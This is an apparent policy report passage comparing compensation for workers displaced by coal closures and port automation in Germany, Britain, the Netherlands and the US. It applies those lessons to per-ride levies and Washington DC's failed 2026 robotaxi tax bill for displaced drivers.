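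Germany's regional programme provides up to €41.09 billion between 2020 and 2038, according to the federal government's progress report (Bundesregierung, 2025). States and municipalities can spend up to €15.09 billion on projects they choose, and the federal government can spend up to €26 billion on research, transport and other investments. The total is eight times the Anpassungsgeld budget, or about €1 million for each of the 40,000 coal workers, though none of it goes to them as personal compensation.

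Very little of this money had reached the regions by the end of 2024. According to IWH's *Gutachten zu Kohlemilliarden* (2025), which summarizes an official evaluation by two economics institutes, the government had committed €24.8 billion to specific purposes but paid out €2.2 billion. In the lignite regions, the federal government had approved 395 state and local projects. Of these, 225 had begun and 16 were finished, with combined funding of about €18 million.

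Transport and research account for about three quarters of the €20.4 billion that IWH could assign to particular uses, and education for about 6 percent. The evaluators could not yet find any effect of the programme, apart from well-advanced individual projects. They expect the investment to help the regions in the long run, because earlier studies generally find that better transport and research raise growth and employment.

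That may be right for the regions but do little for the miners. A mechanic who loses his job at 45 needs work soon, and a research centre that opens ten years later may hire people with different skills. Restoring mined land suits former miners better. NewClimate Institute (2022), drawing on European coal regions, found that restoration gave them temporary jobs and made the places more attractive to businesses and residents. New transport links in the same regions let people commute to jobs farther away, which can help a displaced miner before any new employer arrives.

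The evaluators also warn that Lusatia and parts of central Germany would face serious economic problems even without the coal exit, because their working-age populations are shrinking. They recommend spending more on education, making workplaces easier to reach and attracting skilled workers from abroad. The early retirement scheme works against these measures by paying some of the most experienced local workers to leave their jobs.

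Regional investment is a poor model for compensating drivers. Robotaxi services have started in large cities with many other employers, and the drivers who lose work live all over the city, so new roads or laboratories would mostly benefit other people.

### Britain's closures and the Dutch plan

More than 200,000 British coal miners, about 90 percent of the workforce, lost their jobs between 1980 and 1994. Closures accelerated after the miners' year-long strike failed in 1985, and a third of the mines shut within two years. *Job displacement costs of phasing out coal* (Rud, Simmons and colleagues, 2023) follows 2,152 miners who left the industry between 1979 and 1995, comparing each with a similar manual worker in manufacturing for up to fifteen years.

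Among miners who found work, hourly wages fell by about 40 percent and were still about 20 percent lower fifteen years later. Total earnings, counting miners without a job, fell by 80 to 90 percent in the first year. Over fifteen years, the loss equaled about four to six years of a miner's old pay. The severance in the Spanish example would cover less than half of even the lower figure.

The higher estimate counts anyone missing from the payroll records as earning nothing, although some had become self-employed. It also leaves out benefits and the redundancy payments that many miners received. But even former miners who had jobs lost earnings worth nearly four years' pay. Lower wages explain about two thirds of the highest estimate and lack of work explains the rest, which is another reason to think the German model gives too little weight to unemployment.

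The closures still cost the government money. Rud and colleagues cite research showing that only about 30 percent of people who were miners in 1981 had a job ten years later, and that over half of former miners described themselves as permanently sick or retired early. Some would have stopped working anyway because mining is hard on the body, but many had in effect taken early retirement without a scheme designed for it. Britain also spent money on retraining and on rebuilding mining areas, but these areas remained among the poorest in the country.

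The Dutch closures were planned but quick. Employment in the mines and coking plants fell from 45,000 to 15,000 in the five years after July 1965. *Vijf jaar mijnsluiting en de gevolgen voor het personeel* (Jochems, 1971) traced where the 33,500 people who left had gone. More people left than jobs were lost because the mines hired 3,500 people in the same period.

| Where they went | People |
|---|---|
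| A job with another employer | 13,400 |
| An old-age or disability pension | 5,800 |
| A bridge payment until the pension | 4,800 |
| Back to their home country | 3,900 |
| The state mining company's chemical business | 3,500 |
| Sheltered employment | 2,100 |

The mines agreed not to dismiss anyone unless they had a suitable job to go to or were entitled to early retirement. Miners who moved to lower-paid jobs received 60 percent of the difference in pay for one to two and a half years, depending on age and length of service. About 4,800 people retrained. Part of the support came from the European Coal and Steel Community, the forerunner of the European Union. The Dutch government would apply for this support only once it was satisfied that there were enough replacement jobs and that the unions accepted the closure plan.

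The government also waited to announce the closure of the Maurits mine, which employed 8,000 people, until it could announce a new DAF car factory with 6,000 jobs nearby. Ordinary vacancies and growth in services ended up helping more than planners had expected. Jochems points out that only about half of the people who left needed a new job, since many retired or returned home. He adds that early retirement only postpones part of a region's employment problem, because the retired miners' jobs are not there for the next generation.

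Jochems worked for the state mining company and wrote in 1970, before the last mines had closed. He counted where people went but did not track their earnings over the following years, so his figures can't be compared directly with the British losses. In a World Bank case study, *Ensuring a Just Transition*, Godinho concludes that the Dutch plan avoided severe long-term harm. Planning probably helped, but the Netherlands also had a small mining industry, plenty of natural gas and, in 1965, a severe labour shortage. British miners lost their jobs when unemployment was high. A city can copy the Dutch wage top-ups, but it can't count on a similar labour shortage.

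### The cost per worker, and who was left out

The public cost of coal closures varies enormously, largely because governments have counted very different things.

| Measure | Public cost | Workers | Cost per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Anpassungsgeld | €5 billion | 40,000 | €125,000 |
| Proposed German wage insurance | €615 million | 4,793 | €128,000 |
| German regional funds | €41.09 billion | 40,000 | €1.03 million |
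| Dutch coal subsidies and regional aid | €11.6 billion | 45,000 | €258,000 |

Only the first two rows are payments to workers. The Dutch total comes from a case study quoted by the union IWW, in prices from around the time of that study, and includes subsidies for the price of coal while the mines were still open. Godinho describes the Dutch closures as inexpensive, which is hard to reconcile with that total unless those subsidies are left out. Germany's slow closure of its hard coal mines cost an estimated €38 billion between 2006 and 2018 alone. Godinho finds that its social results were better than Britain's, but much of the money protected miners' incomes in an expensive way, by keeping uncompetitive mines running.

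None of these totals includes everyone who depended on coal. Under the German rules, a subsidiary's workers qualify only if at least 80 percent of its 2019 revenue came from a lignite company. For an outside partner firm, at least 80 percent had to come from specialized work in lignite mining. A 60-year-old mechanic at a repair firm that earned 79 percent of its revenue that way would get nothing, even if he had spent every working day at the mine. The rule excludes firms with only a loose connection to coal, but it tests the employer's revenue when it should test how the worker spent his time.

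The Dutch figures leave out about 800 contractors' workers at the mines in 1965 and the staff of local suppliers. Jochems says most of those firms found other business, though some laid people off and a few closed. He does not say what happened to the 3,900 foreign miners after they went home. He classes their departures as voluntary, but some may have left because they could see the work was ending.

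Women can lose out even when they are not the ones dismissed. Godinho notes that women hold many of the jobs that depend indirectly on coal, and that displaced miners may compete with them for the remaining work. In Romania, women's share of the mining workforce also fell, from 16 to 7 percent, in the seven years after restructuring began. A compensation scheme for robotaxis that covered only drivers would similarly leave out dispatchers, mechanics and people who rent cars to drivers, whose income also depends on drivers' trips.

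## Trading work rules for guarantees in the ports

Governments largely decided what displaced coal miners would receive. Dockworkers on the US Pacific coast could bargain over their compensation because their union had spent decades winning work rules that employers would pay to remove. These rules were agreed limits on how work was done, such as minimum crew sizes, and they made cargo slow and expensive to move. In 1960 the union gave up many of them. In return, employers paid for early retirement and an income guarantee, which promised listed workers minimum pay even when there was no work for them.

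### What employers bought in 1960

The International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU) bargained with shipping lines and cargo-handling companies, which negotiated jointly through the Pacific Maritime Association. According to Keesling (1979), in *An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends*, the union could see that trucks and trains were taking coastal cargo away from ships, partly because dock labour cost so much. It expected new methods to come anyway and feared government intervention if it resisted them. In 1957 it informally decided to let employers "buy out the property rights" that its members had built up in the old work rules.

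The terms appear in the Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960).

| Work rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sling loads (the weight a crane lifts at once) | 2,100 pounds | Same limit where methods had not changed; elsewhere the employer decided, within safe limits |
| Multiple handling | Dockworkers unpacked and repacked cargo that arrived on pallets | Pallets could pass between truck and ship intact |
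| Men in the ship's hold | Eight | Four, plus two for unloading by hand or four for loading by hand |

Loading by hand still took eight men in the hold, so employers saved most where machines lifted and stowed the cargo. They also no longer had to hire men they didn't need.

Employers now had the advantage in disputes about new machinery. If they and the union could not agree on a crew, the employers could start work with the one they preferred, and the men had to keep working as ordered while the case went through the grievance procedure.

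Workers kept their protection against "speed-up", which meant an onerous workload for any one person, not higher output from machines or better organization. They could stop work and wait only over a genuine health or safety problem, and the union pledged that "health and safety will not be used as a gimmick". The wording suggests that employers thought some earlier safety complaints had been a bargaining tactic.

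### What the dockworkers received

Employers agreed to pay $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund they would run jointly with the union. The fund already held $1.5 million from a 1959 contract.

$1.5 million + 5.5 × $5 million = $29 million

Of each year's $5 million, $3 million went to early retirement, death benefits and lump sums for long service. A man who qualified in full could collect $7,920 when he retired. Employers and the union could also jointly require men to retire early.

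The other $2 million a year backed the income guarantee, which promised basic pay for an average of 35 hours a week. The guarantee applied only if the new methods, rather than a slump in trade, had reduced the work. Telling those causes apart could have been as difficult as it was for Trade Adjustment Assistance, but it was never necessary because average hours never fell below 35. In 1966 the fund divided the unspent money among 8,726 men, who received $1,223 each. Keesling gives the surplus as $13 million, but these payments total only $10.7 million.

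The fund behind the guarantee could probably have covered a mild fall in work, but not a collapse. Spread over those 8,726 men, $2 million a year is about $229 each, enough to pay for roughly a week and a half of work at 1960 labour costs. Unspent money built up from year to year, but if the fund still ran short, the agreement allowed the payments to shrink in proportion.

The memorandum also promised pay rather than jobs. Dockworkers got work by the shift from a hiring hall, so they usually risked getting fewer shifts rather than being laid off. Employers owed the guarantee to the men then on the register "minus attrition", so their obligation would shrink over time.

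Only fully registered men, known as A men, had this protection. B men, who took the jobs that A men left, and casuals, hired by the day when registered workers ran short, worked under the new rules without any guarantee. They would also have been the first to lose shifts if work had become scarce, which made it cheaper to protect the A men. A city could get the same result by guaranteeing the income of full-time taxi drivers and letting part-time app drivers absorb the loss of trips.

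### Who got the savings

Keesling's figures come from the employers' records and show how much dock work changed. The tonnage includes all general cargo and a fifth of dry bulk cargo such as grain.

| Year | Tons moved | Hours worked | Tons per hour | Labour cost per hour | Labour cost per ton |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 19.9 million | 23.8 million | 0.84 | $4.13 | $4.94 |
| 1966 | 31.2 million | 26.7 million | 1.17 | $5.89 | $5.02 |
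| 1970 | 39.5 million | 19.7 million | 2.01 | $6.94 | $3.46 |
| 1977 | 56.5 million | 12.0 million | 4.70 | $15.53 | $3.31 |

Between 1960 and 1966, output per hour rose 40 percent and labour cost per hour rose 43 percent, so the labour cost of moving a ton hardly changed. Employers still gained, because under the old methods the higher wages would have made each ton much more expensive to move. Keesling cites a 1966 estimate that put their net gain at $120 million, about four times the size of the fund. He also cites the economist Paul Hartman, who attributed the early improvement mainly to the end of the restrictive rules.

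The saving in any year is the number of hours the cargo would have taken at the 1960 rate, minus the hours it actually took, multiplied by that year's hourly cost. For 1970:

39.5 million tons ÷ 0.837 tons an hour = 47.2 million hours

(47.2 million − 19.7 million) × $6.94 = $191 million

The same method gives savings of about $96 million for 1961 through 1965 and about $563 million for 1967 through 1970. Employers' payments into the fund equalled about 26 percent of the savings in the first period and 5 percent in the second. By 1977 total savings had reached about $4.1 billion.

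These sums overstate what employers could have shared, because they leave out the cost of the new ships, cranes and containers. Containers account for much of the later increase, and some of that increase would have come without the 1960 agreement. Even so, the workers' share fell sharply. The average yearly saving grew about sevenfold, while the yearly payment rose only from $5 million to $6.9 million. Because the payment was a fixed sum negotiated before anyone knew how well the machines would work, employers kept nearly all of the unexpected gain.

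### The guarantee that lapsed, and the strike

The second contract, which ran from 1966 to 1971, had no income guarantee. Employers paid $34.5 million over five years for retirement, disability and death benefits. A man of 62 or older with 25 years' service could collect $13,000 when he retired, $5,080 more than under the first contract. Men who had put off retiring did better than those who had left promptly. To stop others from holding out for the next offer, the contract cut the payment by $83.33 for every month a man stayed after qualifying in full, up to a total cut of $3,000. A city that raised its payments to drivers every few years would give them the same reason to wait.

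The union lost the guarantee just before its members needed it. Hours worked fell by 26 percent between 1966 and 1970 as containers spread. When the contract expired in July 1971, the ILWU began its first major strike since 1948. It wanted its members to handle more of the containers, and it wanted a guarantee with no cap on employers' contributions. Employers wanted to cap them at $6 million a year. The two sides also disagreed about wages and whether employers could hire skilled men permanently instead of through the hiring hall.

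President Nixon's administration obtained a court order that suspended the strike in October, but it resumed in January. The ports were shut for 134 days in all. The settlement in February 1972 raised wages and benefits by 34.3 percent over 17 months, although a federal pay board later reduced the first year's increase. Fully registered workers got a guarantee of 36 hours' pay a week. A royalty of $1 a ton on certain containers packed or unpacked within 50 miles of a port helped pay for the guarantee.

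Employers also eventually got a limit on their contributions. In 1973 they agreed to contribute $6 million a year, and in 1975 they agreed to contribute up to $28 million over three years. They could withhold part of the money if the union broke the contract.

The commitment problem arose in the ports when the guarantee expired in 1966. The old work rules did not return, and union members had to strike to get a guarantee back. In the first hundred days of the strike, they lost about $45 million in pay and benefits, more than seven years' worth of the contributions employers agreed to in 1973. Drivers whose payments expired after robotaxis had taken over would have no comparable way to recover them.

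### Guarantees and container royalties on the East Coast

East Coast dockworkers belong to a separate union, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA). In New York, the ILA accepted smaller crews in 1964 in exchange for a guarantee of 1,600 hours' pay a year. The guarantee rose to 2,080 hours, a full working year, in 1968. Containers then eliminated much of the port's work, so the guarantee had to pay men for hours they did not work. The West Coast guarantee had not had to do this in the 1960s. The New York guarantee later closed to newcomers, and the number of men it covered fell through attrition.

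The ILA also won container royalties, which still exist. USMX's *Master Contract*, the current agreement between the union and the East and Gulf Coast employers' alliance, includes the arbitration award that set the first rates in November 1960. Employers had to pay when workers outside the union packed or unpacked a container away from the pier. The rate rose with the threat to dock work, from 35 cents a ton on conventional ships to 70 cents on partly converted ones and $1 on ships with more space for containers. From October 1961, either side could ask for new rates if the effect on jobs had changed.

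The union added further royalties in 1971 and 1977. Later charges have brought the standard total to $5.60 a ton. Two of the three original $1 royalties pay for yearly cash payments to dockworkers, and most of the rest supports health care and holidays. The first $1 royalty has never risen with inflation and now buys about a tenth of what it did in 1960.

Competition limits how high the charges can go. In 2015 the union and employers cut the total charge from $5.10 to 55 cents a ton on Caribbean routes from several southern ports, because the full amount made it harder for carriers that used ILA workers to compete.

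The royalties also don't compensate the people who lost the most. They go to eligible workers who are still on the docks, including some who started decades after containers arrived. Workers who left because the work had disappeared get nothing. The equivalent for robotaxis would be a charge on each ride that topped up the pay of the remaining human drivers. That might win the support of drivers who expected to stay, but it would do little for those who had to leave.

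### How the West Coast came to accept automation

The West Coast dockworkers' union has repeatedly allowed new technology in exchange for keeping the work that remains. In 2002 employers locked out dockworkers along the whole coast for ten days before the two sides agreed to bar-code scanners, satellite tracking and automatic reading of container numbers. The Pacific Maritime Association's *Summary Letter* (2019) reports that nearly 90 percent of the union members who voted approved the deal.

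The next contract went much further. Under the Pacific Maritime Association's *ILWU/PMA Pacific Coast Longshore and Clerks' Agreement Memorandum of Understanding* (2008), the union accepted that robotic terminals would replace some equipment operators and other dockworkers. In return, it gained the work of maintaining and repairing cargo machinery, including the robots, except at certain existing terminals. The arbitrator who settles disputes under the contract later called this "a huge gain for the Union".

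Employers also agreed to pay up to $25 million a year for the income guarantee. Workers aged 59½ or older with 13 years' service could retire without the usual pension reduction if they applied during one of two six-month periods. The contract's stated purpose for this option was to help them adjust to technology.

Maintenance work keeps union jobs in the port, but a crane operator can't move straight into a mechanic's job. The employers didn't begin a training partnership with a local college until 2018, ten years after the contract. Even if the number of jobs doesn't fall, the workers whom the machines replaced may still do badly.

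In 2019 the union's Los Angeles branch asked the city's harbour commissioners to overturn a permit for automation at one terminal. In their letter of reply, the employers argued that the union had already agreed to automation and that dock jobs in Los Angeles and Long Beach had risen by more than 60 percent since 2002. That increase is weak evidence of how robots affect jobs, because only two terminals in the ports had automated by then and trade had grown. It is better evidence that scanners and tracking did not prevent job growth.

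The current contract, which runs until July 2028, still permits automation but makes it more expensive. The Pacific Maritime Association's *ILWU/PMA Pacific Coast Longshore and Clerks' Agreement Memorandum of Understanding* (2022) sets minimum crews for terminals that introduce automated equipment. For mechanics, the formula is:

minimum mechanics = ship and rail cranes + ¼ × automated vehicles + ½ × automated stacking cranes and straddle carriers

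A terminal with 10 cranes, 40 automated vehicles and 20 stacking cranes would need 30 mechanics across all shifts, 10 for each type of equipment. The terminal could still lay off some of them if cargo volumes fell. The contract also requires two operators for each crane that loads ships, prohibits remote control from outside the terminal and requires the two sides to discuss any use of artificial intelligence.

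Four terminals that already had their own crew agreements are exempt from the new minimums. S&P Global reported that the union had less success in offsetting the automation concessions it had made in earlier contracts.

The strongest new protection is a penalty for companies that fail to assign union work to union members. Such a company can lose its right to introduce new technology at every West Coast terminal it operates or uses until it corrects the failure. A city could back its promises to drivers in a similar way by allowing an operator to add robotaxis only if it pays what it owes into a compensation fund.

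Employers' liability for the income guarantee was $60 million in the first year and is $50 million in each later year. The guarantee covers up to 40 hours a week, according to the Pacific Maritime Association's *PMA-ILWU Contract* (2025). Its benefit cost figures imply about 16,400 registered workers.

$50,000,000 ÷ ($58.85 × 40 × 52) = 408 workers

At the current basic hourly rate, the money could support about 400 people who had no work all year, or about 2.5 percent of the register. Like the 1960 guarantee, it covers gaps between jobs and would not last long if most of the work disappeared.

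### The East Coast restricts automation

In October 2024, 45,000 dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts struck for three days. They went back to work after employers offered a 62 percent raise over six years, but the two sides still had to agree on automation by mid-January. The union feared that semi-automated cranes would replace its members, while employers said that US ports were falling behind Rotterdam, Dubai and Singapore (Fortune, 2025). Nearly 99 percent of the members who voted approved the final contract, according to the ILA (2025).

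The contract runs until September 2030 and bans fully automated terminals and equipment, which it defines as "devoid of human interaction". It also bans remote control of the cranes that load and unload ships. Employers can introduce other technology, but only after a set procedure:

1. The employer notifies the union before buying anything and describes the effects on safety, productivity and crews.
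2. The employer and the local union have 120 days to agree on crews and protections.
3. If they fail, a national committee with equal numbers from each side has 30 days to settle the dispute.
4. If the committee fails, the case goes to arbitration within 30 days, and the arbitrator must decide within 30 days of the hearing's end.

The union can delay a machine by about seven months plus the length of the hearing, but it can permanently block only the technology that the contract bans. The main difference from the 1960 agreement, which let the machines start while the two sides argued about the crew, is that the employer must now settle the crew first.

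An employer that breaks these rules must pay $10,000 a day to the local royalty fund, or $3.65 million a year. That equals the basic pay of about 32 full-time workers at the current top rate of $54 an hour, so a terminal that eliminated more jobs than that might find it cheaper to pay the penalty. The union can also stop work if an employer refuses to acknowledge a violation, which is a stronger deterrent.

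Fortune (2025), citing an unnamed person familiar with the talks, reported in January that ports would have to hire new workers whenever they added technology. The signed contract instead leaves most crew sizes to negotiation, though it requires at least one operator for each new semi-automated yard crane when the terminal is handling ships and trucks at the same time. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* describes the terms as expanding existing protections.

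| | West Coast, to July 2028 | East and Gulf coasts, to September 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated terminals | Allowed | Banned |
| Crews for new machines | Contract sets minimums at newly automated terminals | Agreement or arbitration before purchase |
| Remote control | Only from inside the terminal | Allowed for yard cranes, banned for ship cranes |
| Income guarantee | Up to 40 hours a week, within a yearly limit | None in the coastwide contract |

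The West Coast contract gives dockworkers a claim on the work and income that remain after automation, while the East Coast contract limits the automation itself. The East Coast contract protects existing jobs more directly, but only until 2030, and its limits would be much harder to defend if the machines prevented deaths.

### Safety as an argument

Both sides in the ports have appealed to safety, though productivity and jobs have mattered more. When they announced the eastern deal, the two sides presented it as a way to modernize the ports with semi-automated cranes, "enhancing safety and efficiency" in the words of *Strike Averted*, a summary by the law firm Husch Blackwell. But an appendix to the contract makes the case for keeping people at the controls, stating that operators with cameras, sensors and anti-sway systems can place containers in stacks with two-inch gaps as precisely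 as automated cranes.

The equivalent argument for drivers is that better driver-assistance systems could make human-driven cars safer without displacing anyone. This is a fair objection to comparing robotaxis with older cars, but newer equipment accounted for little of Waymo's advantage in insurance claims.

West Coast union leaders have accepted that machines can make dock work safer. Robert McEllrath, then the ILWU's president, said so in 2009, but added that the union worried companies might use the technology to send jobs elsewhere. In their 2019 letter, the employers relied more on public health, because the ports' clean-air plan lists automated vehicles as an example of equipment without exhaust emissions. That argument supports buying electric vehicles but not automating them, since people can drive electric vehicles too.

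Dockworkers who keep their jobs benefit directly from safer equipment, since they are the most likely to be hurt on a dock. This gives their union a reason to welcome some machines. Most of the safety gain from robotaxis goes to passengers and other road users, and a driver who loses her work benefits only as a member of the public.

### Why the exchange worked

The register showed who qualified for payments and controlled who could work on the docks, so newcomers could not take the remaining shifts while employers paid the existing men to stay idle. A list of drivers based on past trips would settle who should receive compensation, but it would not stop new drivers from signing up and competing for the remaining trips. A city that guaranteed drivers' incomes would probably have to limit new entrants too, as many cities once did with taxi licences.

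A closed register can also make its members very well paid. Full-time registered workers on the West Coast earned an average of $243,000 in 2024, according to employers. Casual workers have to wait to join the register, and those who never do get none of its protection.

Bargaining as a group helped prevent port employers from undercutting one another. The Pacific Maritime Association had 70 member companies in 2019, and any concession the union gave to one had to be available to all, so no company could gain an advantage by refusing to pay for the guarantee. Robotaxi companies have no such association, and self-employed drivers generally have no legal right to bargain together, although a proposal would give that right to drivers in the District of Columbia. A city could still require the same payments from every operator as a condition of its permit.

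Dockworkers also had the power to stop trade, and even small groups still have it. In November 2026, about 250 security workers at Los Angeles and Long Beach, about 2 percent of the ports' workforce, were negotiating a new contract. Their employers said a strike would disrupt terminals that handle more than half of the cargo, according to MarineLink's *Los Angeles, Long Beach Port Workers Extend Labor Negotiations* (2026). gCaptain's *Southern California Port Employers, Watchmen Union Reach Tentative Deal* (2026) reports that the two sides reached a tentative agreement on 21 November.

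In 1960 employers could also enforce the bargain by withholding up to $13,650 from the fund for each day of an unauthorized stoppage. If drivers all logged off for a day, by contrast, many passengers would take a robotaxi.

Trade grew fast enough that the first guarantee cost nothing. Between 1960 and 1966, tonnage rose by 57 percent and output per hour by only 40 percent, so total hours of work increased.

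1.57 ÷ 1.40 = 1.12

Over the next four years, tonnage rose by 27 percent and output per hour by 71 percent, so the hours of work fell by about a quarter.

The same reasoning applies to rides. If robotaxis took 40 percent of a city's trips, total trips would have to grow by 67 percent for human drivers to keep as many as before. If total trips grew by 30 percent, human drivers would lose 22 percent of theirs, and an income guarantee would have to start covering lost income almost at once.

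## Paying for it with a charge on each ton, ride or mile

West Coast port employers paid a fixed sum into the 1960 fund, so the dockworkers' share of the savings shrank as the machines improved. A per-unit charge, such as the container royalties on the East Coast, can avoid this because the money it raises grows with output.

A company that owes a levy can pass the cost on by raising its prices or paying its workers and suppliers less, or it can accept a lower profit. A robotaxi company that owes 75 cents on a ride can't add much of it to the fare if passengers can easily switch to a human driver at the old price. If the city charges human-driven rides too, all fares can rise together, and passengers will probably pay most of the charge. A charge on robotaxis alone also protects human drivers slightly by making robotaxi rides more expensive.

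A levy raises money only as the machines work, so a fund that relies on one is nearly empty when the first people lose their jobs. The levy also brings in less when output falls, which may be when the largest number of people need help.

### The miners' royalty

The United Mine Workers, the American coal miners' union, relied on a levy while machines took over much of its members' work. In the 1950 contract, soft-coal mine owners agreed to pay 30 cents a ton into a welfare and retirement fund, and in 1952 they raised it to 40 cents. The union's president, John L. Lewis, had long argued that a small number of well-paid miners was better than a large number of poor ones, and he let the companies mechanize with little resistance. The contract did not buy out a set of work rules for a fixed sum, as the dockworkers' later agreement did.

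The federal Bureau of Mines recorded what happened next.

| Year | Tons mined | Miners | Tons per miner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 516 million | 416,000 | 1,240 |
| 1960 | 416 million | 169,000 | 2,460 |

Employment fell by 59 percent in ten years, partly because of machines and partly because railways were switching to diesel and households to oil and gas. If each miner had still produced 1,240 tons, mining the coal produced in 1960 would have required about 335,000 people. Lower sales therefore explain about 81,000 of the lost jobs, and higher output per miner explains about 166,000.

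Royalty income held up much better than employment. If the royalty had been collected in full on every ton, it would have raised $155 million in 1950 and $166 million in 1960. A charge per worker would have raised less than half as much in 1960 as in 1950, so charging by the ton was a sensible choice.

But the fund paid for more than displaced miners. It provided hospital and medical care for miners and their families, and a pension of $100 a month from the age of 60 for men with 20 years' service. From 1953, those 20 years had to fall within the 30 years before a man applied. A miner who lost his job after 19 years might never find the extra year of mining work he needed to qualify.

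When money ran short, the trustees cut help for people who weren't working in the mines. In 1954 they ended cash payments to disabled miners and to widows. In 1960 they ended medical coverage for miners out of work for more than a year, and in 1961 they reduced the pension to $75. In 1962 they withdrew coverage from men whose employers had stopped paying the royalty. Many miners displaced by machines lost the medical care that those still working for paying companies kept.

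The trustees did have a problem with income. The royalty came to about 8.5 percent of the average price of coal in 1960, and many small mines could not or would not pay it. The rate stayed at 40 cents until 1971, when inflation had cut its value by about a third. But better management would have left more for the unemployed. A federal court ruled in 1971, in *Blankenship v. Boyle*, that the trustees had left large sums in accounts that paid no interest, at a bank the union controlled.

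Unlike the royalty, a levy on robotaxis would bring in more money as the cars replaced more drivers. But unless the law gave displaced drivers first claim on that money, whoever ran the fund could cut their payments in favour of groups with more influence, as the trustees of the miners' fund did.

### Ride charges and taxi licences

After 2016, two Australian states and Massachusetts charged for rides to help taxi businesses cope with ride-hailing apps.

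| Place | Charge per ride | What it paid for |
|---|---|---|
| New South Wales | A$1 from 2018, later A$1.20 | A$20,000 a licence, for up to two licences; later A$150,000 for each Sydney licence |
| Victoria | A$1 from 2018 | A$100,000 for a first Melbourne licence and A$50,000 each for up to three more |
| Massachusetts | 20 US cents, of which 5 went to the taxi industry | Support for taxi businesses, including new technology and workforce development |

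The Australian payments went to licence owners. Sydney licences had sold for about A$400,000 at their peak, so the first payment covered around 5 percent of that price and the second a little under 40 percent. An owner who rented out the licence and never drove could collect the full amount. A driver who shared fares with the owner had also lost passengers, but couldn't claim these payments without a licence.

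Drivers later received a share of a legal settlement. In 2024 Uber agreed to pay A$271.8 million to settle a class action by taxi and hire-car drivers, operators and licence owners in four states, who argued that it had entered the market illegally. Drivers could not make the same claim against robotaxi companies that wait for permits.

The payment records can't show whether anyone who drove for a living was better off. A city with robotaxis could learn more from how the states raised the money. New South Wales began paying owners before it began collecting the levy in February 2018, so they didn't have to wait for the fund to build up. The state took the risk that there would be too few rides, and could extend the levy if that happened. At A$1.20 a ride, it takes 125,000 rides to pay for one Sydney licence.

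Both states charged taxi rides as well as app rides. This kept the charge small and hard to avoid, but it meant the remaining taxi drivers' passengers helped pay for the buyout. Massachusetts charged only the apps, and its law barred them from passing the cost to riders or drivers. That rule is nearly impossible to enforce against a company that sets its own fares, because nobody can tell why a fare went up by 20 cents.

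Revenue from a ride charge can also fall quickly, as it did in Massachusetts. The state counted about 91 million app rides in 2019 and 35 million in 2020, when the pandemic kept people at home. The taxi industry's share, five cents a ride, fell from about $4.6 million to less than $1.8 million in the same year that taxi drivers lost most of their passengers.

### The Washington bill

The most detailed American plan to charge robotaxis for displacing drivers was Washington, D.C.'s Bill 26-0684 (Council of the District of Columbia, 2026). Charles Allen, who chairs the council's transport committee, introduced it with two colleagues in May 2026. The bill proposed a tax of 15 cents on every mile that a commercial driverless fleet travelled, with or without a passenger. A company would also pay $1 million to apply for its first permit, $5 million when it was approved, and $1.5 million to renew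 it after three years.

All of this went into one fund. Half of what remained after the cost of running the permit programme would support public transport, and the other half would pay for education, training and "workforce development" for ride-hailing drivers who had lost work to the cars or were at risk of losing it. The fund could carry over unspent money to save for later job losses, but the council still had to approve the spending in its budget.

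The fees dealt with part of the timing problem. A company would have paid $6 million before carrying any paying passengers, so the fund would have had money before drivers lost any trips. But the transport department had to report on lost jobs, and propose how to spend the drivers' half, within 180 days of the law taking effect. Paid rides could not start before January 2028, so the department would probably have had no local job losses to study.

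Allen published a revised bill dated 9 November. Rogers (2026), in *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize*, lists the changes.

| | Bill of May 2026 | Revision of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tax per mile | 15 cents | 7.5 cents |
| Application fee | $1 million | $15,000 |
| Permit fee | $5 million | $750 per vehicle |
| Drivers' share, after running costs | Half | A quarter for three years, then nothing |

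For a fleet of 200 cars, the fees fell from $6 million to $165,000. The other quarter of the fund would have gone to transport for people with disabilities, which after three years would also have received the drivers' quarter. Rogers expected paid service no earlier than 2028, even if the council passed the bill in 2026. If the three years began when the law took effect, some of that time would have passed before the tax raised much.

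The revision also narrowed the training to jobs in the driverless car industry. At the July hearing, Waymo's Matthew Walsh acknowledged that drivers would lose jobs but pointed to growing demand for fleet managers and parts suppliers, according to Axios' *D.C. holds first hearing on legalizing Waymo and robotaxis* (2026). Waymo said it would hire hundreds of people at two service centres in the city. Some drivers could do that work, but a scheme that trains them only for it depends on how many people a few companies hire.

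The bill failed in committee on 12 November (Bash 2026, *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*). Help for drivers was apparently still in dispute at the end (Collins 2026, *Amid Questions About Workforce Development, Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Fails in Committee*). No robotaxi company has paid the tax, so any figure for the revenue it would raise is an estimate.

### What the tax would have raised

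Suppose a company ran 200 cars, the most that the May bill initially allowed, and each drove 50,000 miles a year.

200 × 50,000 × $0.15 = $1.5 million a year

Half of that is $750,000 for drivers, before running costs. Uber repeated to the D.C. Council its estimate that each car would displace four drivers, according to The Next Web's *Uber lost the self-driving race. Now it wants to write the rules*. At that rate, 200 cars would displace 800 drivers.

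$750,000 ÷ 800 = $938 per driver a year

The mileage is an assumption, but Waymo's operations suggest it is reasonable and perhaps a little low. The company runs more than 500,000 rides a week, according to Star-Telegram's *Labor sounds the alarm on Washington, D.C., driverless car bill*, and Moneywise puts its fleet at 3,000 vehicles. That is about 8,700 rides per car a year. At five miles a ride, each car would cover about 43,000 miles with passengers. If a third of all its miles were driven empty, the total would be about 65,000. Slow traffic could reduce that total in Washington.

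The size of the fleet has no effect on the amount per driver, because a larger fleet raises more money and displaces more people in the same proportion:

payment per driver = miles per car × tax per mile × drivers' share ÷ drivers displaced per car

The other assumptions matter a great deal.

| Assumption changed | Payment per driver a year |
|---|---|
| None | $938 |
| 30,000 miles per car | $563 |
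| 65,000 miles per car | $1,219 |
| Two drivers displaced per car | $1,875 |
| Drivers receive the whole tax | $1,875 |
| First permit fees included, spread over three years | $2,188 |
| November tax rate and drivers' share | $234 |

Running costs could sharply reduce these amounts. If the mileage tax were the fund's only source of money and administering the permits cost $1 million a year, $250,000 would be left for drivers, or about $313 each.

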